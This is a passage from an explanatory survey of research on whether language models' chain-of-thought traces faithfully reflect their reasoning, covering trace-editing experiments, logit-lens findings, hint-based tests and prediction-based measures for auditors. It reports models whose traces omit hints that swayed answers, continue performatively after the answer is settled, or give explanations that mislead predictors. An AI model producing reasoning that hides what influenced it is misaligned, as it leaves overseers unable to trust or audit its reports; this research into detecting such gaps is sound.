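von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the traces of nine open reasoning models in seven ways, including false facts, random characters and passages from Wikipedia. After most changes, the models still reached the right answer in a majority of eight attempts on nearly every problem. In one case, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, and the model continued, "Wait, no, that's not quite right." The answer didn't change, but the model had clearly responded to the inserted text. An unchanged answer can therefore mean that the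 model ignored the mistake or that it read the mistake and repaired it, and only the rest of the trace reveals which.

All nine models had already solved the problems in this test, so recovery was probably easier than it would be on harder problems. Recovery also took more text. Inserting a Wikipedia passage made every model's traces at least 50% longer on average.

The wording of a trace can matter as well as its logic. When another model paraphrased a partly written trace, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, even though the content was supposed to stay the same. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, such as "let me check", and the models continued in the same confident style. The traces became shorter in seven of the nine models. Lanham and colleagues found little effect from paraphrasing in 2023, but their model wrote only about four sentences per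 trace and had less opportunity to correct itself.

Influence can also vary within a trace. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens, which reads a model's likely output from its internal layers. At each step, they compared whether the right answer had become probable inside the model with whether the trace had stated it. The two agreed on only 61.9% of steps across nine open models. In 58% of the mismatches, the model's internal estimate had stopped changing while the trace went on. Replacing the text of steps like these changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points (p = 0.78).

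The method tracks only the probability of the right answer, so it could miss other work the model does in those steps. Still, if traces from two variants differ only in text written after the answer was settled, the difference reveals little about how the model reached that answer.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

All these experiments except the logit lens examine only the model's inputs and outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they change the input or the trace and check whether the outputs still fit together. A model could produce its answer and its explanation by different internal processes, and the two could still agree every time. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore call self-consistency necessary but not sufficient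 for faithfulness.

Results differed widely between existing tests run on the same 11 models and five tasks. The researchers who ran this comparison also proposed their own measure, which compares the words of the prompt that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation. They describe it as a step closer to the model's internal processing, but still a measure of self-consistency.

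Traces from different versions of a problem can be faithful even if they are inconsistent with each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash might actually have relied on hemispheres for one question and dismissed "south of" as meaningless for the other. Both traces would then be faithful accounts of incompatible reasoning, but they would leave out why the model switched. Arcuschin and colleagues accept part of this criticism by describing their results as evidence about "behavioural faithfulness", which they distinguish from faithfulness to the model's internal computations.

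To check whether a faithfulness test works, researchers need explanations that they know to be faithful or unfaithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created them by giving one copy of a model the false belief that Berlin is the capital of France and another copy the false belief that London is. Both copies answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but the explanation "because Berlin is the capital" is faithful only for the first. A good test should give that explanation a higher score for the first copy than for the second.

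Across two models and four tasks, no test reliably beat the 50% expected from guessing. The paraphrasing test did best, picking the faithful explanation 51% to 61% of the time. On simple factual questions, the truncation test picked it 75% of the time for one model and 42% for the other. Cutting a trace short can leave an unfinished sentence unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model may be reacting to that. Some of the low scores may instead come from the set-up, because the models did not seem to adopt the false beliefs in one of the four tasks.

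Many studies add a hint to the prompt, such as a professor's suggested answer, and call a trace unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the trace never mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that such a trace may just be incomplete, as any short account of a complicated process must be. When the researchers generated 16 traces per question with one small model, the probability that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take this as evidence that the model left the hint out of some traces for brevity rather than misrepresenting its reasoning.

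That figure is less reassuring than it looks because most readers see only one trace. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces would have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. For hints in the prompt's metadata, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer through a trace that never mentions it. Whether we call such a trace unfaithful or incomplete, an auditor reading it for improper influences would miss the hint.

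### Predicting the next answer

Another reply is to judge explanations by whether they help people or other models predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, criticise tests that depend on errors because such tests become less informative as models improve. In the reversed-question test, for example, a model with complete factual knowledge will answer both questions correctly, even if its answers are fixed first and its reasons are made up afterwards.

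Mayne and colleagues asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar case, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and the conclusion was the same when the predictors saw reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that gave the same answer, so they seem to contain some information about the model itself.

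Explanations could also mislead. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading an explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight, killing four men, instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that it would not take active measures when the death toll was equal either way. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve.

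The benefit may not extend to other kinds of task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied a similar test to unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. The original explanations from two Qwen models gave predictors no advantage. The paper suggests that the difference in tasks could explain why its results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues.

Prediction works differently on strictly isomorphic problems, which neither study used. The obvious guess is that the model will give the same answer to the lemon version as to the pen version, and for a strong model this is nearly always right. A trace can improve on that guess only by showing when the answer will change. If the guess is already right 99% of the time, a trace can help only in the remaining 1% of cases, so measuring the improvement would take a very large test.

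### What a reader or auditor can infer

A single trace is most useful when a reader can check every step. If every step is valid, the answer is right, even if the trace does not faithfully describe how the model found it. An error in a trace is a reason to doubt the answer, though the answer may still be correct. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are better for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones. Their conclusion applies better to factual questions, where a trace may present a false date as certain, than to proofs that a program can check.

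A single trace cannot show whether it influenced the answer, whether the model would reason the same way again, or whether something it doesn't mention affected the answer. An auditor can expose an unmentioned influence by comparing traces and answers from repeated runs of each version of the problem. For example, neither of the published traces about the Ajay River mentions the order of the two places, but the difference between 200 answers in each order shows that the order had an effect.

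Finding no contradictions is weaker evidence. If a model contradicted itself on 0.14% of pairs, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, an auditor who tested 100 pairs would find no contradictions 87% of the time. Finding none in 300 pairs would suggest only that the rate is probably below 1%.

An auditor who can edit traces can learn more by moving them between versions. Suppose a model solves the pens version but fails the lemons version. The auditor could rewrite the pens trace to be about lemons, remove its final answer, place it after the lemons question and let the model finish. If the model usually gives the correct answer, seven, then it had trouble writing the right steps. If it keeps giving the wrong answer, something about the lemons version is affecting the answer independently of the trace.
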